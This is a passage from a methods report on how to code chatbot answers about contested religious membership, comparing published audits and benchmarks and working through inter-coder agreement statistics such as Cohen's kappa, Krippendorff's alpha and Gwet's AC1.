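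"Scholars classify them as Christian" is harder to code, because scholars usually appear in an answer as experts, not as parties to the dispute. *Attribute*, a page from an annotation guide, distinguishes between a writer who attributes an idea, and has essentially no stake in it, and one who endorses it, treating it as valid and reliable. "Scholars classify" attributes the view, since scholars can classify wrongly. "Scholars have shown that they are Christian" endorses it and is a ruling, as is "Scholars classify them as Christian, so yes."

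Coders can usefully record a little more when an answer cites unnamed authorities. In *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for news articles, annotators mark whether a source is named, its type, and which titles or offices the writer offers as credentials. Recording the same details for chatbot answers would show whether a chatbot usually cites experts for one side and only believers for the other.

"Under Pakistani law they are not Muslims" is a criterion-relative statement with Pakistani law as the criterion. Timoneda's scoring rules for Catalan independence, by contrast, treat an answer that rests purely on legality as a position that leans toward Spain. One of their examples is "the referendum was illegal, so no", where "so" marks a conclusion drawn from the law. A chatbot that says "Pakistani law defines Ahmadis as non-Muslims, so no" is likewise giving a ruling, because it uses the law to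 answer a question about religion. If it leaves out "so no", it has only said what the law provides. If the chatbot gives only the law to a user who never mentioned Pakistan, its choice of criterion is slanted, and the criterion field will show this over many answers.

"They are Christian in the sense that they follow Christ" is also criterion-relative, because a speaker can add that this is the wrong sense. But "They are Christian, in that they follow Christ" is a ruling, because it gives a reason for an unqualified claim.

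The "sense" version still assumes that Latter-day Saints do follow Christ, which some of their critics would deny. The same problem arises when a conditional assumes that Ahmadis deny the finality of Muhammad's prophethood. In both cases the coder should keep the label and add a "disputed application" mark, which means that a party denies the sentence's assumption about who meets the criterion. Calling such sentences rulings would be too strong, because the chatbot hasn't said the criterion is right. But without the mark, an auditor would miss that the chatbot has taken a side on a point of doctrine.

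"It depends on your definition, but broadly yes" has two clauses. The first names no criterion and favors neither answer, so its direction is open. The second is a hedged ruling, because "broadly" here means something like "on the whole". A speaker who said "Broadly yes, but anyone who says yes is mistaken" would contradict himself. Coders could reasonably read "broadly yes" as "in the broad sense, yes", which is criterion-relative, so the codebook should include the phrase as an example.

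A coder can't interpret a one-word "Yes" without seeing the question. In Timoneda's study, a simulated user asked whether Nazism was evil and then pressed twice for a straight answer. After the second press, 85 percent of the replies had five words or fewer. The two language models that scored the replies didn't see the question. In many cases one gave a bare "Yes" a 5, for neutrality, and the other gave it a 0, the score for defending Nazism, although in context it was the strongest possible condemnation. These scores made two of the systems, Grok and Gemma, appear to soften under pressure. Timoneda then scored short replies that began with an affirmation as 10, which changed 75 of Grok's answers and 99 of Gemma's, and the apparent softening disappeared.

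The coder should therefore combine the question and the reply into one full statement and code that statement. A "Yes" to "So are they Christians?" becomes "Latter-day Saints are Christians", which is a ruling. A "Yes" to "So their own church says they're Christians?" becomes an attribution, and a "Yes" to "So they'd fail if the Nicene Creed is the test?" becomes a criterion-relative statement. A bare "Yes" to "So they aren't Christians?" could mean that they are Christians or that they aren't. It is still a ruling, but the coder should record its direction as unclear.

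In the last case, the chatbot presents a criterion as the only one, as in "A Christian is someone who accepts the Nicene Creed. Latter-day Saints don't accept it." Together these sentences entail a ruling, but a coder working strictly clause by clause would miss it. The codebook therefore needs an exception for answers that assert a criterion as correct and then say that the group meets or fails it. The coder joins the two clauses and records one ruling. The exception does not apply when the chatbot mentions only one criterion without asserting that it is correct. "If a Christian must accept the Nicene Creed, Latter-day Saints are not Christians" remains criterion-relative even if it is the whole answer, because the "if" allows for other criteria.

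### Two mergers that lose information

A chatbot can misreport a party's view in an attribution or misapply a criterion in a criterion-relative statement. If auditors who care mainly about rulings merge these two types of statement into one category, such as "neutral", they can't tell which kind of mistake a chatbot tends to make. They also have nowhere to put the "disputed application" mark.

The merger also hides a way chatbots can steer users. Users who read an attribution know whose view it is and can discount it if they don't trust that party. A conditional about the Nicene Creed leaves out who requires the creed and whether anyone disagrees. A chatbot that applied the creed whenever someone asked about Latter-day Saints would answer "no" every time, but in the merged category it would look the same as one that always reported both sides.

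Timoneda's study makes a different merger, counting as refusals both answers that deflect and answers that describe the different sides without endorsing any. By that definition, Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, refused 100 percent of the time on abortion, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent. We can't tell from Gemma's figure whether the model explained the arguments or changed the subject.

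Timoneda had good reason to do this, because he wanted to know whether a system takes a position and for which users, and neither a description nor a deflection takes one. He also points out that comparable studies recorded a refusal only when a model explicitly declined, which is rare, so they missed most of the ways chatbots avoid taking a position.

Counting attributed views as a refusal is a more serious mistake on membership questions. A user who asks whether Ahmadis are Muslims and learns who says so, who denies it and why has received an answer, arguably the best one available, while a user who is only told to consult a religious leader has learned nothing. If OpenAI wants ChatGPT to leave religious truth to believers and their leaders, then reporting what those people think seems to meet that goal. An audit that coded such a report as a refusal would give it the same score as an answer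 that made no attempt to address the question.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with a similar problem since February 2001, when neutrality became the English edition's first policy (Risker, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, 2026). Two of their terms closely match the codebook's labels. Editors say an article uses "wikivoice" when it asserts something in Wikipedia's own voice, which corresponds to a ruling. They use "in-text attribution" for a sentence that says whose view it is giving, which corresponds to an attribution.

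Whether a Wikipedia editor should attribute a claim or state it as fact depends on the claim. Wikipedia's policy, as its co-founder Larry Sanger quotes it in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, is to "avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts". Wikipedia's citation style page, *CITESTYLE*, adds that biased statements of opinion always need in-text attribution. Its example is the claim that people must reason as if behind a veil of ignorance to reach fair decisions, which an article should present as the philosopher John Rawls's argument rather than as fact. But Wikipedia's "Attribution needed" page advises editors not to demand attribution for simple facts like "The Earth is round". By these standards, an article shouldn't say in its own voice that Latter-day Saints are or aren't Christians, but it can say without attribution that they use the Book of Mormon.

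Attribution can also mislead. According to the citation style page, crediting The New York Times with the news that the sun will set in the west suggests that only the newspaper has discovered this. Setting Charles Darwin's view of evolution beside that of one man who thinks humans arrived in pods from Mars makes the two views look equally well supported. Chatbot answers about disputed membership can mislead in the same way. "The church says its members are Christians, but a blogger disagrees" contains only attributions, but it makes the opposition look negligible.

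Any codebook for chatbots should distinguish footnotes from in-text attributions, as Wikipedia's citation style page does. That page tells editors who attribute a claim in the text to add a footnote as well. The links that many chatbots now attach to their answers are like footnotes. If a chatbot writes "Latter-day Saints are Christians" and links to a church website, the sentence is still a ruling, because it asserts membership without attributing the claim to anyone. The link only shows where the chatbot may have got the claim.

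The weak point of Wikipedia's rule is that someone has to decide which claims are seriously contested, and Sanger thinks editors often decide this badly. He complains that the article on the COVID-19 lab leak theory says, in Wikipedia's own voice, that there is no evidence of a laboratory's involvement, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy have disputed this. He thinks editors should seek consensus only on how an article describes a dispute, never on which side is right. He also says the article on Yahweh presents secular professors' views of early Israelite religion as though every Bible scholar agreed, and ignores religious scholars who don't.

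Sanger's examples show that editors can break a clear rule about contested claims by deciding that a claim isn't contested. They don't show how often this happens, because he chose them to make a case. A chatbot developer who adopted Wikipedia's rule would also be tempted to treat contested claims as uncontested, for instance with users in Pakistan who regard the status of Ahmadis as settled. Coders don't have to decide whether a claim is contested, because the auditor has already selected questions on which the parties disagree. They only have to record whether the chatbot makes the claim itself or attributes it to someone else.

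A short statement of principle still needs detailed rules. Risker describes a proposed baseline standard, put up for discussion in June 2026, for small and young Wikipedias that lack the time to write their own policies. The proposal requires articles to be impartial and to summarize the points of view in reliable sources, but it doesn't say when to attribute a claim in the text. English Wikipedia's policy contains everything in the proposal and much more. An audit codebook that told coders only to "mark answers that take a side" would also lack the detailed rules they need.

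Instead of attributing the opinion that someone is the best baseball player, Wikipedia's editors can give his batting average and let readers judge. Asked whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, a chatbot could likewise reply only that they worship Jesus Christ, use the Book of Mormon and don't accept the Nicene Creed. The codebook has no label for such answers, which don't rule on membership, report anyone's view of it or apply a criterion. Coders should put them in a separate category, "facts only". Counting them as non-answers would repeat the mistake of treating an informative reply as a refusal.

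## What audits of deployed chatbots have counted

Researchers have graded thousands of chatbot answers about abortion, religious conversion and Christian doctrine, but none of their schemes matches the codebook above. An answer that only reported what Latter-day Saints and their critics think would count as a refusal in one study, would probably get a middling score in another, and would get full marks in a third.

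Preliminary searches found no published audit that sorts answers to membership questions into rulings, attributions and criterion-relative statements. The audits discussed here come closest. Where they describe how they graded answers, one can infer where each of the three kinds would fall, but not confirm it, because the graders were labelling answers to other questions.

### Taking a position and leaning toward one

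Timoneda's September 2026 audit is the nearest match because it records whether a chatbot gives a view of its own. He ran 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a political identity over seven short messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Users on the same topic differed only in the views they expressed, and some revealed nothing and just asked the question. The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

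Two language models sorted the answers into "takes a position", "refuses" and "asserts a default". Taking a position includes presenting a balanced view as the chatbot's own, and refusing includes describing the sides without endorsing any. An answer asserts a default if it states one side as correct without framing it as an opinion. This was the most common way of answering the question about climate change.

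On abortion, GPT refused in 7 percent of its answers, DeepSeek in 76, Mistral in 78, Grok in 85, Claude in 92 and Gemma in 100. These figures pool every kind of user and both rounds of pressure. When users revealed nothing about themselves, GPT refused 2 percent of the time and each of the others did so at least 98 percent of the time.

The systems can clearly take positions. They almost never refused to say whether Nazism was evil, and on climate change only Gemma refused more than occasionally, in 16 percent of its answers. On pizza, all six moved toward the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion reflects a policy rather than an inability to answer. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that gave only attributions on membership questions, although an outsider couldn't tell whether its developer had intended that pattern.

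An overall refusal rate can obscure differences between users. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but refused 97 percent of the time with everyone else. DeepSeek seldom answered. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average position when it did answer ranged from almost 0 for strong conservatives to above 8 for the most liberal answers.

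An audit of membership questions could miss the same pattern. Suppose a chatbot tells Latter-day Saints that they are Christians and tells evangelicals that Latter-day Saints are not. Its ruling rate is 100 percent with both groups, so it looks consistent if the auditor records only that rate. To detect the difference, the auditor would have to vary who is asking and record which way each ruling went.

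Chatbots also showed leanings before the user asked a question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the same two models score the replies to users' opening statements about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, although it later refused most of the direct questions. A membership audit that coded only the reply to "So are they Christians?" would miss any agreement the chatbot had expressed three messages earlier.

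Timoneda's categories fit rulings and attributions fairly well. "Yes, Latter-day Saints are Christians" could count as either taking a position or asserting a default, because his instructions put any clear yes or no in the first category and any view presented as the obvious answer in the second. The same ambiguity arose with climate change, where the two automated judges most often disagreed about whether a statement of the consensus was a position or a default. To get a ruling rate, an auditor could add the two categories and subtract the answers that endorse a balanced view. An answer made up of attributions counts as a refusal.

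Timoneda's instructions accept a commitment "even if hedged or brief", so a hybrid answer that reports both sides and then reaches a conclusion counts as taking a position. His scheme therefore treats hybrids much as the any-ruling rule does.

Criterion-relative statements have no obvious place. "Under Article 260(3) of Pakistan's constitution, Ahmadis are non-Muslims" doesn't express the chatbot's own view, so a judge would probably call it a refusal. But under the instructions, an answer that takes a stance while claiming neutrality asserts a default, and a judge might well think that an answer citing only Pakistan's constitution does this. The scoring rules for Catalonia treat a purely legal answer as leaning toward Spain, but they don't settle the matter, because they apply only after a judge has decided that an answer isn't a refusal.

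IssueBench, a 2025 benchmark of how language models write about political issues, grades which side a text favors. Its scale includes "mostly pro" and "mostly con" for hedged answers, so it can be used to code hybrids. "Some churches disagree, but Latter-day Saints are Christians" would be mostly pro, while a bare "Yes" would be more strongly pro. Timoneda's judges, by contrast, have to code a heavily qualified answer as either a position or a refusal.

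A grade of "mostly pro" doesn't show how the text came to favor a side. A chatbot could get that grade by surveying the parties fairly and then ruling for the Latter-day Saints. It could also slant the answer without committing to a position, by giving the Latter-day Saints' reasons at length and their critics' in half a sentence. Similarly, a conditional about the Nicene Creed might count as mostly con on its own, but as balanced if the chatbot added a second conditional that favored the other side.

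### Encouraging conversion and mentioning religion

A chatbot can favor a religion without asserting anything about its truth or boundaries. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, looked for this by giving a chatbot a prompt describing a conversion and then one describing its reverse. In each prompt, a user says he has belonged to one religion all his life, feels drawn to another, and would like to hear the chatbot's thoughts. The study is part of AllFaith, the CEFE-AI group's benchmark.

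The researchers used 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, which gives 182 ordered pairs (14 × 13). They asked 20 models about each pair and got 3,640 replies. After comparing GPT 5.4's grades with those of six people, they had it grade the replies from 1 (strongly discourages changing identity) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

For each religion *r*, let *J* be a model's average grade when people are joining *r* and *L* its average grade when people are leaving. The study calculates two figures for each model:

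- Asymmetry: the average of |*J* − *L*| over the 14 religions
- Supportiveness: the average of *J* + *L* − 8, where 8 is twice the midpoint of the scale

If a model averages 5 for people joining the Catholic Church and 5 for people leaving it, the pair counts as 0 toward its asymmetry and 2 toward its supportiveness. If it averages 5 for joining and 3 for leaving, the pair counts as 2 toward asymmetry and 0 toward supportiveness. A chatbot can therefore score as perfectly symmetric whether it encourages every convert or urges every convert to reconsider. Israelsen and colleagues consider both policies defensible.

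No model treated conversions symmetrically. On average, the models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, encouraging people to join these religions more than to leave them, and disfavored atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 had the strongest asymmetries. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of all kinds, while most of the others tended to encourage them. The differences were in tone, and no model openly advocated a change of religion.

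The meaning of the asymmetries is less clear. Some religions don't accept new members, and a chatbot that warns a would-be convert about this is giving useful information. For reasons like this, Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the asymmetries amount to bias. The group is less careful in its press release, *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (CEFE-AI, 2026), which says that every model showed "religious bias".

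The grades don't record who is committed to a claim. A lifelong evangelical who feels drawn to the Latter-day Saints might get a different reply from each of three chatbots. One replies "You would be leaving Christianity" (a ruling), another "Many evangelicals would say that you were leaving Christianity" (an attribution), and a third "If the Nicene Creed is essential to you, you would be leaving Christianity" (a criterion-relative statement). All three would discourage someone who wants to stay a Christian, so a judge who graded only encouragement might give each a 3. A hybrid would be graded on its overall tone.

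Israelsen and colleagues also had to classify Latter-day Saints. Their list puts Catholics, evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants under "Christian", and Latter-day Saints under "Minority religions" with Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses. The grouping is not a ruling on whether Latter-day Saints are Christian. The researchers added the minority religions to see how models treat smaller groups, and five of the six authors work at Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saint church sponsors. But a reader who saw only the list might take it as a "no". A chatbot can give the same impression by listing Christian churches and leaving one out. The codebook has no label for this because such a list contains no clause about membership.

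The other AllFaith study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), covered 150 everyday questions and 27 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (mainly religious). The researchers then changed every score above 0 to 1, so a single mention of religion counted. The mean was 0.084, which means about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

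That figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots mention religion in everyday ethical advice. The researchers began with 343 questions and asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. They kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' behavior differed most, and this selection pushed the mean down.

The paper is also inconsistent about which subjects led models to mention religion. According to the abstract and discussion, models mentioned it more readily on abstract subjects such as death and truth than on practical ones such as grief and marriage. The results section instead lists grief among the themes with higher scores, and questions about meaning and purpose among those with lower scores.

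The benchmark could not have included a membership question. Most of its questions come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers filtered out any that used openly religious words (their examples include "Christian" and "Muslim"). They wanted questions where religion was relevant but not mentioned.

Under this method, the invented ruling, attribution, criterion-relative statement and hybrid about Latter-day Saints would all get a 1. So would the invented non-answer that sends the user to a trusted religious leader, because mentioning one is enough. The full scale from 0 to 4 would hardly distinguish these answers, since Wingate and colleagues designed the score to detect silence about religion, and any real answer to the question is entirely about religion.

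### Grading answers by a religious standard

The *AI Christian Benchmark*, first published in 2025, openly grades chatbots by Christian teaching. The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical Protestants, produced it with its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics. The researchers put seven common questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", to seven systems, and seven Christian scholars graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or above means that an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, and 80 or above means that it also reflects the network's Foundation Documents and other historic Protestant creeds and confessions.

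DeepSeek R1 ranked first and Perplexity second, and The Gospel Coalition describes both as guiding readers toward the Christian faith. It found that Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.7 guided readers away from the faith, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 4o took an "all sides" approach, giving roughly equal space to different religions. Answers to "What is the gospel?" scored an average of 66, and no other question averaged above 57.

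These scores measure agreement with one tradition, and a Muslim or Latter-day Saint panel would have ranked the systems differently. An answer that faithfully presented Latter-day Saint teaching about God could hardly reach 65, because the church doesn't accept the Nicene Creed, which defines that threshold. The Gospel Coalition says it doesn't want chatbots to prefer any religion and that every tradition should be able to make its best case. Yet its grading penalizes pluralist answers even when their Christian content is sound. For example, the Gospel Coalition acknowledges that GPT 4o gave brief answers consistent with the Nicene Creed, but faults it for hedging them and for spending more words on other perspectives.

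But the scholars also rewarded answers that contained no ruling. The Gospel Coalition opens its report with a DeepSeek answer on the resurrection, which it contrasts favorably with one from Llama. The DeepSeek answer says that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars consider it highly probable. Both claims are attributions, so neither commits the chatbot to a view on whether Jesus rose. Another DeepSeek answer that the report praises includes the phrase "yes, according to the teachings of Christianity", which is an attribution or a criterion-relative statement, depending on how one reads "according to". The high-scoring answers all put the Christian case first and present it as strong, so the grades track slant at least as much as commitment.

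The Gospel Coalition recommends that chatbots answer questions about a tradition from the consensus of its adherents and then offer other perspectives. This would work well for "What do Catholics believe about baptism?" but not for "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?", which concerns two traditions. If the chatbot treats it as a question about Latter-day Saints, the consensus of adherents is yes. If it treats it as a question about Christianity, the answer depends on which Christians it consults and whether it counts Latter-day Saints among them, which is what people dispute.

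*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French version of the 2026 edition, gives results for 46 models on theology, ethics, knowledge of the Bible and emotional attachment. The researchers asked the ethics questions with and without a phrase such as "in Christianity". For example, one question asks whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it, and its pair asks whether this is wrong *in Christianity*. The mean score was 2.3 out of 5 without the phrase and 3.9 with it.

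The rise of 1.6 points is good evidence that the models could have given more Christian answers the first time, because a two-word phrase can't teach a model any ethics. Graham and Noble don't count the lower score as a fault in itself. They write that they don't expect secular companies' chatbots to give Christian answers unless someone asks for them, and that their interest is in the size of the gap. But they still call pluralism an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology and ethics.

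The phrase changes how a coder classifies the answer. "No, it isn't wrong" is a ruling when it answers the plain question about adultery, while "Yes, it is wrong" is criterion-relative when it answers the question about Christianity, because the user has supplied the criterion. A chatbot that gave both answers would not have contradicted itself, but an auditor who saw only the replies would wrongly conclude that it had.

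The scores don't explain why the mean was only 3.9. Some models may have misstated Christian ethics, and others may have stated it correctly and then added secular views that the graders didn't want. Models may also have followed a different church from the graders, because Christians disagree about divorce, contraception and much else. A prompt with the words "in Christianity" specifies the religion but not the church, so the chatbot has to choose one. The 2025 edition claims that every system can reach 100 out of 100 if the user is much more specific and asks for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a named tradition.

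This matters more for membership than for adultery. The questions "Are Latter-day Saints Christians, according to Christianity?" and "Are Ahmadis Muslims, according to Islam?" provide no usable criterion, because the parties disagree about what each religion requires. A chatbot that answered "According to Islam, no" would be taking the majority's side on who speaks for Islam, although the sentence looks like a report or an application of a rule. To test whether chatbots can apply a criterion, an auditor has to name one that both sides can identify, such as the Nicene Creed or Article 260(3).

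FiqhQA, a 2025 benchmark on *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, ties each ruling to one of the four Sunni schools of law. "Ruling" here has its ordinary legal sense, a decision about what Islamic law requires or permits. Under the codebook, an answer that gives a particular school's position is an attribution or a criterion-relative statement, and graders can mark it right or wrong without deciding which school is correct. They could grade answers to "By the Nicene Creed, are Latter-day Saints Christians?" in a similar way if they first agreed on how to apply the creed.

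FiqhQA also scores abstention, meaning whether a model declines to answer. This differs from Timoneda's refusal. A model that isn't sure what the Hanafi school teaches does better to admit it than to invent a position, whereas a chatbot that describes both sides of the abortion debate may know enough to answer and still withhold its own view. Both kinds of non-answer could appear in an audit of membership questions, the first as "I don't know whether the Catholic Church has ruled on this" and the second as "I don't take sides on this."

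### The audits compared

The table shows how each kind of answer would be coded if the question were about membership. A "hybrid" answer attributes views to the parties and then gives a ruling.

| Audit | What it grades | Ruling | Attribution | Criterion-relative statement | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | Whether the chatbot gives a view of its own | Takes a position or asserts a default | Refuses | Probably refuses | Takes a position |
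| IssueBench | Which side the text favors | Pro or con | Depends on how evenly it treats the parties | Depends on which criteria it mentions | Mostly pro or mostly con |
| Israelsen and colleagues | How strongly the reply encourages a conversion | Depends on tone | Depends on tone | Depends on tone | Depends on tone |
| Wingate and colleagues | Whether religion comes up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The Gospel Coalition | Agreement with the Nicene Creed and Protestant teaching | High or low, depending on its direction | High if it favors the Christian case, lower if it covers all sides equally | High if it applies the graders' own criterion | Depends on its conclusion and the space it gives to other views |
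| Graham and Noble (ethics questions) | Agreement with Christian ethics | High or low, depending on its direction | Probably lower if it is pluralist | The usual form of a direct answer when the question says "in Christianity" | Depends on its conclusion |
| FiqhQA | Correctness by a Sunni school, and abstention | No separate grade | Correct if it reports the school accurately | Correct if it applies the school's law accurately | No separate grade |

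## How far human coders agree

The codebook above is untested, so we don't know how often two people using it would choose the same labels. But researchers have measured agreement on similar tasks, such as finding attributions in news articles and classifying chatbots' refusals. Their figures are easy to misread because the usual measures depend on how common each label is as well as on how often the coders agree.

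### Cohen's kappa on 100 invented answers

Suppose two coders separately label the same 100 answers about Latter-day Saints and give each answer one label. The counts below are inventions.

| | Coder 2: ruling | Coder 2: attribution | Coder 2: criterion-relative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: ruling | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Coder 1: attribution | 4 | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| Coder 1: criterion-relative | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
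| Total | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |

The coders chose the same label for 30 + 32 + 14 = 76 answers, so their observed agreement, *Po*, is 0.76. They would have agreed on some of these by chance. Coder 1 used "ruling" for 40 percent of the answers and coder 2 for 35 percent. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "ruling" for 0.40 × 0.35 = 14 percent of the answers. The same calculation gives 18 percent for attributions and 4 percent for criterion-relative statements, so the agreement expected by chance, *Pe*, is 0.36.

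Cohen's kappa is the improvement on chance that the coders achieved, divided by the largest improvement they could have achieved:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*) = (0.76 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 100 answers. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.76.

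Kappa doesn't show which categories the coders disagreed about. Of their 24 disagreements, 12 were between "ruling" and "attribution", the distinction that matters most for a ruling rate. Another nine were between "attribution" and "criterion-relative", and three were between "ruling" and "criterion-relative".

An auditor can raise kappa by making the codebook cruder. Suppose she merges attributions and criterion-relative statements into one category, "no ruling". The coders now agree on 30 rulings and 55 other answers, so *Po* rises to 0.85. *Pe* rises to 0.53, and kappa to about 0.68. The coders haven't improved, but nine of their disagreements were between the two merged categories and no longer count.

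This can tempt auditors to use the cruder codebook, because many researchers judge agreement by fixed thresholds. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on coding texts, suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. Here, agreement falls below that value with the full codebook but not with the cruder one. An auditor should therefore settle the categories before calculating agreement, or report kappa for both versions.

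Merging categories doesn't always raise kappa. If the auditor merges rulings with attributions instead, twelve disagreements disappear, but chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa stays at 0.625.

### Several coders and several labels

Cohen's kappa applies to two coders who have both labeled every answer. In a larger audit, five people might share the work, with some answers going to three of them and others to two. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this:

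α = 1 − *Do* / *De*

*Do* is the observed disagreement, or how often two labels for the same answer differ. *De* is the expected disagreement, or how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. An answer labeled by three coders gives three pairs to compare. If one of them skipped it, it gives one pair, and if only one coder labeled it, it gives none and is excluded. Alpha weights the pairs so that each remaining answer counts in proportion to its number of labels.

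In the invented example, *Do* is 0.24. The two coders together assigned 200 labels, of which 75 were "ruling", 85 "attribution" and 40 "criterion-relative", so *De* is 0.642 and alpha is 0.626. With two coders and no missing labels, alpha and kappa are usually this close.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful when coders record an answer's labels as a set. Suppose one coder finds an attribution and a ruling in an answer, and another finds those two plus a criterion-relative statement. Kappa would count this as a complete disagreement, although the coders agree on two of the three labels.

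Rebecca Passonneau, a computational linguist, devised a measure for such cases called MASI, which multiplies two numbers, *J* and *M*. *J* is the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance between the sets is 1 − *J* × *M*, and alpha uses these distances to calculate *Do* and *De*.

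| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | *J* | *M* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, ruling | Attribution, ruling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution, ruling | Attribution, ruling, criterion-relative | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| Attribution, ruling | Attribution | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Attribution, ruling | Ruling | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Attribution, ruling | Attribution, criterion-relative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| Attribution | Ruling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

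MASI treats all labels as equally important, which is a drawback here. If one coder finds both the ruling and the attribution in a hybrid answer and another finds only one of them, the distance between the coders is 0.67, whichever part the second coder missed. But under the any-ruling rule, only missing the ruling changes how the answer counts. An auditor who reports alpha with MASI should add a separate kappa for whether each coder found a ruling.

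### Lopsided samples

Kappa can be very low even when coders hardly ever disagree. Timoneda reports agreement by topic between two automated judges that chose among three labels, and kappa is calculated the same way for human coders. On Nazism, the judges agreed on 98.0 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.249. Kappa was higher on climate change, at 0.649, although the judges agreed on fewer of the answers (88.6 percent).

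Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind these figures:

*Pe* = (*Po* − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement is (0.980 − 0.249) / 0.751, or about 0.973, for Nazism and (0.886 − 0.649) / 0.351, or about 0.675, for climate change. Nearly every answer about Nazism took a position, so two judges who gave that label almost automatically would have agreed about 97.3 percent of the time. The real judges could have beaten chance by at most 2.7 percentage points, and they beat it by about 0.7. Timoneda explains the low kappa in the same way.

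| Topic | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 96.2% | 0.926 | 49% |
| Abortion | 95.2% | 0.887 | 58% |
| Catalan independence | 93.5% | 0.868 | 51% |
| Climate change | 88.6% | 0.649 | 68% |
| Pineapple on pizza | 93.9% | 0.598 | 85% |
| Nazism | 98.0% | 0.249 | 97% |

The judges agreed slightly more often about pizza than about Catalan independence, but their kappa for pizza was much lower. Kappa is usually closer to the raw agreement rate when coders choose among many labels, because they seldom agree by chance. In *A Computational Analysis of Collective Discourse* (2012), two annotators sorted 100 tweets about Sarah Palin by which of ten claims they contained. They agreed on 93 percent of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.913.

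Timoneda's judges had a kappa of 0.885 across all topics but only 0.249 for Nazism. Pooling mixes topics on which most answers are refusals with topics on which almost none are, so the labels are more evenly balanced and chance agreement falls to about 47 percent. An audit that pooled answers about Latter-day Saints and Ahmadis could likewise report a good overall kappa even if its coders had done badly on one of the groups.

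The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 to deal with lopsided samples. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. If there are *q* labels and π is the average share of answers to which the two coders gave a particular label, then

*Pe* = Σ π(1 − π) / (*q* − 1)

where the sum runs over all the labels. This estimate gets smaller as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's gets larger. Gwet's reasoning is that coders guess only when an answer is hard, and that a sample in which nearly every answer gets the same label probably contains few hard ones. If Timoneda's judges used each label about equally often, AC1 would be about 0.98 for Nazism and 0.86 for climate change, which puts the topics in the same order as raw agreement. For the 100 invented answers it is 0.65, close to kappa.

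AC1 can be far too high when the rare label is the one the auditor cares about. Suppose two coders each find three rulings in 100 chatbot answers, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 96 answers: the shared ruling and the 95 that neither flagged. AC1 is 0.96, while kappa is 0.31. Both coders would report a ruling rate of 3 percent, although they mostly disagree about which answers contain the rulings.

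For this reason, auditors should also report agreement for each category. A simple measure is the share of a label's uses that the other coder matched. In the example of the seldom-ruling chatbot, the coders used "ruling" six times between them and matched on two of those, so their agreement is 0.33 on rulings, compared with 0.98 on answers without a ruling. In the larger invented example, agreement is 0.80 for rulings, 0.75 for attributions and 0.70 for criterion-relative statements.

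Auditors can also put more suspected rulings into the sample they use to test their coders. This gives a better test of whether the coders can recognize a ruling, but the resulting kappa applies to the test sample rather than the audit.

### Annotated news articles

The closest precedents for membership coding come from linguists who have marked up news articles. The most relevant is FactBank, which records separately what a writer and a quoted source are committed to. FactBank's annotators reached a kappa of 0.81, according to *FactBank 1.0*, a catalogue entry from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the collection.

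Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, divides the work into three tasks. Annotators first identified the words that introduce a source, such as "say", then the sources themselves, and finally how certain each source was that an event had happened. LDC credits the good result partly to this order, which let annotators build the hard tasks on easier ones. The annotators also had tests for distinguishing the degrees of certainty, much as the commitment test distinguishes a ruling from a report.

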